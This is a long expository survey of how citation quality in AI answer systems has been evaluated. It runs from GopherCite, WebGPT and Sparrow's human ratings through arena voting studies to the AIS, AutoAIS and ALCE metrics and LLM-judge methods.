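GopherCite's best ELI5 system scored 66.9% at first, but only 59% when Glaese and colleagues had people rate it again with the same interface and a test set of the same size (121 questions). The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap could be due to chance, or to a different group of raters. A difference of a few points between two systems rated on separate occasions is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

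### Supported but false

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues announced *GopherCite* on DeepMind's website in 2022 and wrote that participants had found its answers to fact-seeking questions correct, with satisfactory evidence, about 80% of the time. But the raters had judged whether the evidence convinced them, without checking the facts elsewhere. When the host of AXRP asked how many of the approved answers were correct, Irving said he thought false ones were "quite infrequent" but that the team had not computed a good estimate.

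False answers were common on TruthfulQA, the set of questions designed to elicit misconceptions. Menick and colleagues had people rate the same answers in two ways. In the first, raters saw each answer with its quotation and applied the usual criteria. In the second, they saw the answer without the quotation, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative.

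Raters found 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% truthful and 22.2% both truthful and informative. Even if every truthful answer was also supported and plausible, 36.9% of all answers passed GopherCite's test without being truthful, which is more than three in five of those that passed.

Training the model to cite did not make it more truthful either. The original Gopher, with a suitable prompt and no sources, scored 21.2% for answers that were both truthful and informative. It scored 31.0% on truthfulness alone, which was higher than GopherCite. This was partly because Gopher more often gave uninformative replies, which can count as truthful, while GopherCite almost always committed to an answer.

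In one of these failures, GopherCite claimed that Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted the company's slogan as evidence. In another, it was asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. It answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do that. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true. Under their instructions, an answer they knew to be false could not count as supported, so strictly they should have rejected these. But the quotations supported the answers in a sense, and the researchers' training data for raters had not covered metaphor, satire or fiction.

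Better instructions might fix that part of the problem, but the researchers saw a deeper one in the task, which requires a quotation for every answer. Few people would bother to write that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a search is unlikely to find a quotation for the true answer, while the slogan is easy to find. The model therefore has good evidence for the false answer and none for the true one, and a rater who accepts a loose reading of "supported" rewards the false answer.

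Another TruthfulQA question shows, by contrast, how much GopherCite's answers depend on what people have written down. Asked what percentage of the brain humans typically use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it". The belief that people use only 10% is so widespread that there are articles debunking it, and GopherCite quoted one.

Abstaining would probably not catch the Red Bull answer, because the reward model learned to predict raters' approval and raters approved of that answer. Menick and colleagues suggested letting a model argue from common sense when no quotation exists. In their announcement, they also proposed that the model ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of the advertisement.

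### What one quotation cannot establish

Some true claims have no suitable quotation because the evidence is spread out. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a model would have to list the occupation of every president. Supporting a claim about the share of Wikipedia articles that contain a certain word requires counting those articles. Other claims need several passages and an argument that connects them, but GopherCite could give only one source and no argument. Irving told AXRP that the team had wanted to get a single quotation right before building a system that used several.

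A single quotation can also be cherry-picked. It may come from a study that others failed to replicate, or present one side of a dispute as settled. Like the WebGPT researchers, Menick and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy. They doubted that a list of approved sources would solve the problem of unreliable pages, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every topic.

### LaMDA and Sparrow

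Two other systems from 2022 show what changes when people provide a different kind of feedback. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot that learned to cite mainly by imitating crowdworkers. They used a search tool to research any factual claims in its statements, rewrote the statements to match what they found and added web addresses. The model learned to do the same to its own drafts. In one conversation, its draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had influenced the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it dropped the claim and said instead that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, linking to a gallery's website.

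Known sources could support 73.2% of LaMDA's responses that made claims about the world, and 65% of its responses that needed a citation included one. These figures are not comparable with GopherCite's because the first measures whether any known source supports the response, and the second counts responses that give their source's URL, excluding those that state well-known facts.

Sparrow applied GopherCite's approach to conversation. Raters chose between four replies, two with evidence and two without, and judged whether each reply with evidence was plausible and supported. A program, rather than the model, now selected the quotation by cutting up to 500 characters from the web page around the snippet that Google returned. In conversations, raters judged 78% of the best system's replies with evidence to be plausible and supported. Glaese and colleagues also used outside sources to check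 a small set of conversations for correctness. They rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but added that it was not hard to find questions it got wrong.

When Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow with GopherCite on ELI5 questions, raters judged 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's to be both supported and plausible, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet they preferred Sparrow's answer 63% of the time, so their preference must have reflected something that the yes-or-no judgements of support and plausibility did not record.

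## Why did the field look for a replacement for human raters?

Human ratings took thousands of hours to collect, went out of date as models changed, and were hard for other groups to repeat. From 2023, researchers also showed that people's approval of a cited answer can be a weak guide to whether its citations support it.

### The hours behind the labels

Nakano and colleagues report that a comparison took a WebGPT rater about 10 minutes on average and a demonstration about 15. The 21,548 comparisons therefore took roughly 3,600 hours and the 6,209 demonstrations roughly 1,550, which together is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. This total excludes each prospective contractor's paid trial of a few hours and the time the researchers spent checking that work by hand.

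To monitor quality, the researchers rated about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. Raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, with a tie against a definite choice counting as half an agreement. Random choices would agree about half the time, so each label is quite noisy, and a reward model needs many such labels to improve a little.

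For WebGPT, doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8 percentage points. If that trend held, the next 1.8 points would take another 16,000 comparisons, or about 2,700 hours of rating, and the 1.8 points after that would take more than 5,000 hours.

Finding suitable raters was slow too. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues recruited from a crowdsourcing platform and accepted only people in the United Kingdom who spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first screening, 100 of them rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. Only 24 reached the required 85% agreement with the researchers on all three judgments (plausible, supported and preferred). Three more rounds of screening brought the pool to 113.

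A test of 20 comparisons is short, and with a pass mark of 85%, a candidate could disagree with the researchers on at most three. The test also selects for people who see the task as the researchers do. This makes the labels more consistent, partly by excluding people who disagree.

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1.00 to assess each response with citations. Each assessment took about four minutes, for an intended rate of $15 an hour. At that rate, WebGPT's roughly 5,100 hours would have cost about $77,000. OpenAI may well have paid more, since most of its contractors had degrees. A company that trains models with 175 billion parameters can afford that, but few university groups could spend as much on one system.

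Expert raters are even scarcer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, describe expert judgments as slow and expensive to obtain, especially in specialised fields. Their platform lets researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote between two answers with citations. It collected 20,832 votes in about eight months, slightly fewer than the number of comparisons collected for WebGPT. But its 47 models form 1,081 possible pairs, so each pair has only about 19 votes on average.

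### What automation could save

Even before automatic attribution rewards, a reward model rather than a person scored each answer during training. WebGPT's reward model scored all 64 candidates for each question, and GopherCite's scored at least 16,640 answers during reinforcement learning. An automatic attribution reward therefore replaces another model at this point in training, and the human work it saves comes before and after.

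Training a reward model for human preference requires collecting labels, because the model has to learn from people's comparisons of answers much like the ones it will score. A model that checks whether a source supports a claim can instead learn from pairs of texts that others labeled for different purposes, as DeepMind's use of the FEVER dataset had already shown.

Raters also have to label new answers as training changes the model's output, which is why DeepMind repeated its cycle of rating and retraining six times. A support checker takes only a claim and a passage as input, so its accuracy should depend less on which model wrote the claim. It can still fail on kinds of claims that were not in its training data.

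Evaluation also takes up raters' time. Nakano and colleagues set aside a quarter of their comparisons for evaluation, which amounts to about 900 hours of rating. Even so, they used human evaluations sparingly when adjusting the training settings, and put less effort into tuning their two smaller models.

In their experiments on the effects of data and model size, WebGPT's developers replaced human judgments, which they called "noisy and expensive", with scores from a second reward model trained on a separate part of the comparisons. These scores predicted people's preferences well when the system chose among several answers. The developers did not vouch for the scores on models trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, where they knew the scores might be unreliable.

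DeepMind economised by using small test sets. Menick and colleagues used three raters from their regular pool for each Natural Questions example. For each ELI5 example, they used six from a wider pool because they expected to discard some of the work. New raters first answered four easy practice questions, and about 15% were excluded for getting too many wrong.

Small test sets give imprecise results. GopherCite's best score on Natural Questions was based on 115 questions and had a margin of error of 6.1 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it would take 460 questions and raise the number of ratings for each system tested from 345 to 1,380. Many training choices change a model's quality by only two or three points, which a test of 115 questions will usually miss. An automatic scorer can make differences of that size visible by judging thousands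 of answers from every version of the model, provided that its mistakes don't favour one version over another.

### Ratings that others could not repeat

A human rating applies only to the answer the rater read, so the comparisons that OpenAI released contain no ratings of a new system's answers. A group that builds a new system has to find raters, and different raters may give different results. This is one possible reason why GopherCite's ELI5 score fell when DeepMind had people rate it again.

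The audit by Liu and colleagues suggests what a smaller group can manage. They put 1,450 questions to each of four commercial search engines and got roughly 5,500 responses. Judging each response took four minutes and cost at most a dollar, so the main round took about 365 hours and cost no more than about $5,500. A university can afford that once, but not after every training run. The responses also date from February and March 2023, so someone has to pay for a new round to find out how well later versions of the same products cite.

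Zhao and colleagues describe the same difficulty with expert-annotated tests. Most are small and fixed, and they soon go out of date in a fast-moving field.

An automatic scorer removes much of this. A group without 113 screened raters can download a published model and run it, and two groups that use the same version in the same way should get nearly the same score for the same answer. But a repeatable score may still be wrong in the same direction every time, whereas the random errors of many independent raters tend to cancel out.

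### Useful answers with poor citations

The field's first reasons for replacing human raters were cost and repeatability. Google researchers introduced AutoAIS in 2022, before any of the studies discussed below of how well people's approval of an answer tracks whether its cited sources support it.

Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Their questions ranged from ordinary Google queries to essay topics from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The 34 annotators had passed a qualification test. They first read a response with its citations hidden and rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that it was fluent and that it was helpful and informative. They then set aside any sentence that made no claim about the outside world. Finally, they read the cited pages and judged whether each one supported the sentence that cited it fully, partly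 or not at all.

The last step yields two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their cited sources support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their statement. A response that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

| Search engine | Usefulness (out of 5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
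|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, yet annotators rated the responses 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness. They rated YouChat the most useful of the four engines, although its citations supported only one sentence in nine. Engines with higher citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentences, tended to be rated less useful (correlation −0.96).

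That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on four averages and the usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points. The annotators also rated usefulness without seeing the citations, so the citations could not affect their ratings. The result suggests that an answer can seem helpful even when its citations are poor, but it doesn't show that people ignore poor citations when they can see them.

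Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the pattern. A web page almost certainly supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. Of the four engines, Bing Chat stayed closest to its sources' wording and had the highest precision. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but the answer was of little use. An annotator who rated that answer low for usefulness was right, so a low rating for a well-cited answer isn't always the rater's mistake.

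### Votes and the number of citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from people who could see the citations. The researchers ran a public website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better response. They gathered 12,652 votes in seven weeks of 2025, and the dataset includes users from 136 countries. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the same kind that links comparisons to reward scores, and included features of the answers to see which features were associated with winning.

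Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209 on a standardised scale, so a lead of one unit in citations raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55% between two otherwise evenly matched answers. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which corresponds to about 58%.

The researchers next tested whether the content of the citations mattered. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each response into claims, read the web page cited for each claim, and labeled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations were almost equally associated with winning, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues concluded that voters do not distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones and may be swayed by the mere presence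 of a citation.

This is the most direct evidence that people's votes don't track whether citations support the claims, but it has weaknesses. The analysis is correlational, and models that retrieve more of the web tend to cite more pages, so people may have voted for the fuller information rather than the citations. A language model assigned the labels, and its "irrelevant" category was broad. It included invented connections, but also loosely related pages and claims that went slightly beyond their source, some of which a careful reader might accept. Still, if voters had been checking citations, the gap between 0.29 and 0.27 would probably have been wider.

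Votes also varied with the type of source cited. Citing Wikipedia was weakly associated with losing (−0.071), while citing technology sites, community blogs and social media was weakly associated with winning (0.057 to 0.073). When the researchers read some of the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent events. In one case, the user had asked for sports news and preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages. Preferring the fresher page is sensible, but it reflects how well the source fits the question rather than whether it supports the answer.

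Miroyan and colleagues treat a user's vote as a record of whether the user got what they wanted, not as proof that the winning answer is correct. In their view, only the user knows what they wanted. Three experts who judged 100 of the same pairs agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. That is above the 50% expected by chance, but low enough that personal taste could have influenced many of the votes.

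### Do experts vote differently?

SciArena offers a partial comparison because its voters are researchers. The first phase involved 102 of them from engineering, healthcare, natural science, and the humanities and social sciences. SciArena also removes two of the confounding factors in Search Arena. It gives both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers, so neither can win by searching more widely, and it strips out bold text and bullet points that might sway a voter.

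Under these conditions, the number of citations barely mattered. Zhao and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 in Search Arena. Citations that contradicted their claims counted against an answer, with a coefficient of −0.154. These voters seem to have noticed at least the worst failures of support.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons with a clear winner, separating the effect of citations from those of length, content, subject and the models involved. After this adjustment, each standard deviation increase in the number of citations reduced an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Greater diversity of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

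They measured diversity by entropy,

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations of one paper give a diversity of 0, and one citation of each of four papers gives 2. The researchers thus preferred an answer that drew on several papers to one that cited the same paper again and again.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from the ResearchQA dataset, made by annotators with doctoral-level training. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and extra citations lowered it by 6.5. These annotators also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the numbered citations did not match the reference list. Such a mismatch can indicate an invented source, and a reader can spot it without opening a paper.

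*OmniScientist* (2025), by contrast, reports that people who compared AI-written literature reviews consistently favoured the ones with more citations. It attributes this to readers taking frequent references as a visual sign of expertise. In one pair, an answer with only five citations had little chance of winning, and more selective answers often lost even when they discussed their sources in greater depth. But having only five references may be a real defect in a literature review, which is supposed to cover its field, while five might be plenty for a direct answer to a narrow question.

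Expertise probably helps, though these studies do not establish how much. SciArena and Search Arena differ in their questions, models and voters, so the gap between them could have several causes. Hou and colleagues measured how many citations an answer had and how varied they were, but not whether the cited papers supported the claims. They also warn that experts can judge citations lazily. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) used human preferences to check an automatic benchmark for research assistants. It recommends closer attention to annotators' expertise because expertise affects how accurate the evaluation is and how subjective the task seems.

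### Preference votes and support judgments

The evidence above covers both preference votes, in which people say which response is better, and support judgments, in which they decide whether a text establishes a claim. The complaint that people reward the wrong thing applies mainly to preference votes, especially casual ones. The complaint about cost applies to both, but it is the main complaint against support judgments because someone has to read the source.

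Trained people give fairly consistent answers when researchers ask them directly whether a citation supports its sentence. Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed on this 82% of the time, while WebGPT's raters agreed on which answer they preferred overall 73% of the time. Chance agreement explains part of the difference. About three quarters of the citations were good, so two people guessing in those proportions would agree about 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for a choice between two answers.

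A clear rule also helped. WebGPT's raters had to decide which claims were common knowledge and needed no source. Liu and colleagues told their annotators that every claim about the outside world needs a source, even "The sky is blue". The annotators agreed 94.6% of the time on which sentences to check.

WebGPT's trained raters looked for unsupported claims, but its reward model learned only from their overall preference. The behaviour of anonymous voters on a public website is weak evidence of how these raters judged. The stronger complaints about GopherCite, whose reward model also learned from support judgments, are the expense, the small test sets and the false answers that raters accepted.

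Nakano and colleagues considered breaking their ten-minute comparison of two answers into simpler tasks. They did not think this would be easy, but they called it a promising direction. Liu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence procedure is one way to do it, but raters no longer judge which of the two answers is better.

Replacing human raters with an LLM while keeping the broad question would not solve the problem of validity. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of scientific answers to four LLM judges, which could not open the cited papers, and asked which response was best. On the SciArena pairs, the judges favoured diverse citations by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the researchers who had rated them. On ResearchQA, the judges did not show the annotators' strong dislike of mismatched references.

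The researchers then tampered with the reference lists. Changing the publication years or shuffling the words in the titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong paper, lowered that preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the four judges. A reader checking a claim would find a wrong address much more troublesome than a wrong year. Any judge needs the source text and a narrower question about whether it supports the claim to catch that kind of fault.

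## How was the human judgment of support turned into an automatic score?

Researchers first reduced the judgment to a yes-or-no question, whether a source supports a statement, and then used a natural language inference (NLI) model to answer it. Google researchers wrote the question in 2021 and automated the answering in 2022. In 2023 a group at Princeton University extended the automatic test to long answers with several citations per sentence. LLM judges with more detailed instructions have since replaced NLI models for much of this work.

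### AIS and the "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) introduced AIS, short for Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree that it is true "according to" the source. In the paper's example, the source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968). The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes even though the paragraph doesn't give his age, because a listener can work it out from the dates.

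In a conversation, a system might output only "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that against a source without knowing who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. The test therefore applies to the sentence's full meaning in context, which linguists call its explicature. In this example, the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

Raters don't need to learn this theory. They answer two questions:

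1. Can you understand all the information in the response?
2. Does the source fully support all of that information?

Raters answer the first question with the source hidden and see it only if they answer yes. Rashkin and colleagues found hiding the source crucial for keeping raters strict, since people who can see it may use it to fill the gaps in an unclear answer. On the second question, a response fails if it is misleadingly worded, leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail, and one unsupported part makes the whole response fail.

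Neither question is about whether the statement is true. Rashkin and colleagues avoided absolute judgments of factuality and left source quality to a separate measure. AIS has no counterpart to GopherCite's rule against accepting answers that raters knew to be false, so the claim that Red Bull gives you wings would count as attributable to a page that says it does.

AIS also leaves out relevance and repetition, because it is meant to measure attribution separately from other qualities. A response can therefore pass by repeating a source sentence that doesn't answer the question. An AIS rating covers only support, which WebGPT's overall preference had combined with relevance and usefulness.

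The narrower question still takes some skill to answer. In one of the paper's hard cases, the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, and the source lists three films of 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the cinema versions. Five people therefore judged each example, and the majority decided. They came from a team of nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, who trained on a pilot of 50 to 100 items and explained every rating in writing.

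Human rating was still expensive under AIS, but AIS turned the task into one a machine could attempt. Its second question is whether one of two texts establishes the other, which is almost exactly what NLI models already judged.

### AutoAIS gives the question to an NLI model

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) introduced the first automatic version in *RARR*, which describes a system that adds sources to text a language model has already written. RARR generates search questions about the text, retrieves web pages and edits any claim that disagrees with them. For example, it changed the year of an Indian pay commission's report from 2016 to 2015. The researchers kept human AIS ratings as their final measure but needed a faster score during development. They called it auto-AIS, which later papers write as AutoAIS.

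The score takes four steps:

1. A program splits the text into sentences.
2. A model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone. "He was 25 years old" would become a sentence that names Harrison and the album. This rewriting does the job of the explicature.
3. An NLI model receives a piece of evidence as the *premise* and the sentence as the *hypothesis*, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis.
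4. The program keeps the highest probability for each sentence and averages these over the text.

For a text $y$ with $|y|$ sentences and a set of evidence snippets $A$, the score is

$$\text{Attr}_{\text{auto}}(y, A) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{s \in y} \max_{e \in A} \text{NLI}(e, s)$$

Suppose a text has two sentences and two snippets. If the snippets' probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 for the first sentence and 0.1 and 0.3 for the second, the score is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6.

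The NLI model came from *TRUE* (2022), which compared 12 automatic methods for checking whether one text is consistent with another. *TRUE* converted 11 existing datasets to a single yes-or-no format and found that large NLI models were among the best methods. One of its examples shows why matching words is not enough. The source says that Tommy Lee produced some tracks that feature Michael Beinhorn on drums, while the second text says that Beinhorn produced them with Lee on drums. A measure like ROUGE would rate the two texts as very similar because they share nearly every word, even though the second text swaps the two men's roles.

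RARR used a newer version of the model, and so did Bohnet and colleagues when they applied AutoAIS to short answers. It is a version of Google's T5 language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on six datasets:

- SNLI and MNLI, two large general collections of sentence pairs labeled for entailment;
- FEVER, the fact-checking dataset that DeepMind had used to construct comparisons for GopherCite;
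- VitaminC, which pairs facts with sentences from before and after a revision to Wikipedia, so that a small edit can change the right label;
- SciTail, which comes from science questions;
- PAWS, which contains pairs with swapped words, like the one about Tommy Lee.

None of these datasets consists of answers with citations. The model learned to recognize entailment from other kinds of text, and its users assumed it could do the same for cited answers.

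The model receives the word "premise" followed by the evidence, then the word "hypothesis" followed by the claim, and it outputs "1" or "0". The score is the probability it assigns to "1". A low score can mean that the evidence contradicts the claim or just doesn't mention it, because the model has only two possible outputs.

RARR averaged the probabilities, while Bohnet and colleagues counted an answer as supported if its probability was at least 0.5. If every claim in a test receives 0.6, the system scores 60% by averaging but 100% with the threshold. Bohnet and colleagues also included the question in the hypothesis along with the answer, because an answer such as "230 million years ago" is not a complete claim without the question, which was about the first dinosaurs.

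In December 2022, a Google researcher uploaded the model under an open licence as *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*, so other groups could run the same check on their own systems.

AutoAIS makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats each sentence as one claim because, as Gao, Dai and colleagues noted, linguists don't agree on what a claim is. It expects evidence for every sentence, so a sentence like "I agree" lowers the score. A single snippet has to support the whole sentence, and one that does is enough even if another snippet contradicts it. RARR gives the example of a sentence saying that California produces the most peaches in the United States. Searching for that sentence found an article that repeated it, while searching with a neutral question found a newer article that named South Carolina. With the first article as evidence, the sentence would pass.

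### ALCE scores whole answers

A sentence in a long answer often needs more than one source, and the answer can also cite sources that add nothing. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with a benchmark called ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). A system receives a question and a large collection of 100-word passages, and must write an answer that cites up to three passages for each statement, which for most questions means each sentence. ALCE uses the TRUE model to compute citation recall and citation precision, which Liu and colleagues had measured with human annotators.

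The model's output, $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$, is 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Let $C_i$ be the passages that statement $s_i$ cites.

*Citation recall* is 1 for a statement that has at least one citation and for which

$$\phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1$$

where "concat" means joining the cited passages into one text. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

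*Citation precision* looks at each citation separately. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations can support the statement without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 1$$

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

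Suppose an answer about George Harrison has three sentences:

- **A.** "*Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968" cites [1] and [2]. Passage [1] gives this date, and [2] is about another album.
- **B.** "*Wonderwall Music* was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles" cites [3], which only lists the album's tracks.
- **C.** "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out" cites [4] and [5]. Passage [4] gives his date of birth, and [5] gives the album's release date.

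If the NLI model judges every case correctly, A and C are supported and B is not, so recall is 2/3. The table shows how the five citations score for precision.

| Citation | Supports the sentence alone? | Do the others support it without this one? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | Yes | No | 1 |
| [2] | No | Yes | 0 |
| [3] | No | There are no others | 0 |
| [4] | No | No | 1 |
| [5] | No | No | 1 |

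Three of the five citations count, so precision is 3/5. Neither passage [4] nor passage [5] supports sentence C alone, but removing either would leave the sentence without enough support. RARR's version of AutoAIS would probably have scored sentence C as unsupported, because it never combines snippets.

The definition allows some redundancy. If [2] also gave the release date, both citations for sentence A would count. Gao, Yen and colleagues wanted this because writers often cite extra sources for credibility, and readers may welcome them for claims such as medical advice.

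The formula gives no credit for partial support. Suppose [2] said that the album came out in 1968 but didn't give the month. The benchmark's human raters would have given it credit, because it partly supports a sentence that is fully supported overall, and precision would rise to 4/5. The formula gives it 0, since the NLI model can only output yes or no. The definition can also penalise a good set of citations. If a sentence cites three passages and any two of them together are enough to support it, each one counts as irrelevant, and the sentence has full recall and zero precision. Gao, Yen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recognise partial support, but it did poorly.

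ALCE's developers also assumed that almost every sentence needs a citation, and found that this was nearly always true of the answers they studied. Because the citation scores measure only support, a system can do well on them without answering the question. When the researchers submitted the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself, recall and precision were both 99.4%. The first two sentences of that passage alone scored 98.7%. ALCE therefore reports fluency and correctness alongside the citation scores. The full passage scored 20.8 for fluency, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT's answers. The two sentences were fluent but contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

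### From NLI models to LLM judges

Researchers can change what an LLM judge evaluates just by changing its instructions, whereas an NLI model is limited to the task it was trained on. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to use LLMs as judges of attribution. It prompted general language models, fine-tuned smaller ones, and tested them on answers from Microsoft's New Bing search engine. The judges often failed on fine details, such as numbers and cues in the surrounding text.

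The transition was gradual. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024), a study of answers about long documents, still used specialised checkers. It compared them on three of its datasets and chose TRUE for two and a newer model, MiniCheck, for the third. *CiteEval* (2025) objected that NLI-based metrics judge a citation with too little context and treat entailment as the only mark of a good citation. It went back to human ratings of citations and built model-based metrics to predict them.

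In the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search technology, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether citations supported the statements they were attached to. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) prints the model's instructions, which derive directly from those for human raters. They tell GPT-4o to check whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" before the statement, which is the AIS test. They also warn that fluent text may hide slight inaccuracies, in almost the same words as a warning given to RARR's human raters.

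LLM judges made very large evaluations practical. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of search engines and deep research agents (systems that search at length and write long reports), made about 80,000 judgments of support. A person spending one minute on each judgment would need more than 1,300 hours.

### What judges decide in 2025 and 2026

The metrics from 2022 to 2024 mostly checked sentences against short passages. Current evaluations often assess long reports that cite whole web pages, so a typical one extracts claims with their citations, fetches each cited page and uses an LLM to judge whether the page supports the claim.

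#### Finding the claims

A long sentence may contain several facts, and ALCE fails the whole sentence if any one of them is unsupported. *WebCiteS* (2024), a project on summarising Chinese search results, trained a model to split sentences into smaller claims, then checked each claim with an NLI model.

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tests citations with a method called FACT. An LLM extracts each statement with the web address it cites and removes pairs that repeat the same fact from the same page. A program then fetches the page, and the LLM labels the pair "support" or "not support". The main results are citation accuracy, which is the share of pairs labeled "support", and the average number of supported citations per task. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) instead does the extraction with an ordinary program that reads the report's formatting, so this step does not depend on an LLM's judgment.

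Checking each pair separately is simple, but it loses the credit ALCE gave to sources that support a sentence only in combination. If the five passages about Harrison were five web pages, only the pair of sentence A and [1] would pass. Pages [4] and [5] would each fail because neither establishes Harrison's age alone, and citation accuracy would be 1/5, compared with 3/5 for ALCE's precision. A full web page contains more than a 100-word passage, so evidence split across sources should be less common in practice. Citation accuracy also doesn't account for uncited claims. A report with one well-cited sentence and fifty uncited ones could score 100%, although its count of supported citations would be low.

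#### Deciding what needs a citation

TREC marked every sentence without a citation as "no support". This is simple but penalises sentences that need no source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which looks for the origin of errors in deep research systems, first asks an LLM whether each sentence needs a citation and discards those that don't. The prompt comes from *LongCite* (2024), a project on citing passages in long documents.

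*ReportBench* (2025) has an LLM list uncited factual claims separately, leaving out opinions, vague statements and common knowledge. WebGPT had also made an exception for common knowledge, but in *ReportBench* an LLM decides what qualifies.

#### Grading partial support

According to *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023), early work used two labels and later work used three: the source fully supports the statement, supports it insufficiently, or contradicts it. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) added a fourth label for irrelevant sources. Unlike AutoAIS, these labels distinguish a source that contradicts a statement from one that supports it insufficiently.

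TREC's judge chooses between full, partial and no support, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. Weighted precision divides the total points by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences. In an example from Thakur and colleagues, an answer's first sentence has partial support, its second has full support and its third has no citation. The answer's precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. To save money, both the human raters and GPT-4o judged only the first citation in each sentence, so a sentence like C, which needs two citations for full support, could not correctly receive full marks.

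*InsightRAG* (2026), a system that writes surveys of scientific papers, uses similar labels but counts both full and partial support in its "supported" rate. A partially supported claim therefore scores zero under AIS, half a point at TREC and a full point in *InsightRAG*. This difference in scoring alone could give two systems with equally good citations very different percentages.

Specialised fields have more detailed rules. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compares clinical claims with quotations from medical guidelines. It must reason before giving a verdict, whereas TREC's judge gave only a label. The verdict is "contradicted" if the quotation contradicts any point in the claim, even if the quotation supports other points. When two labels fit equally well, the judge chooses the stricter one. It may use the question to identify the patient the claim is about, but never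 as evidence.

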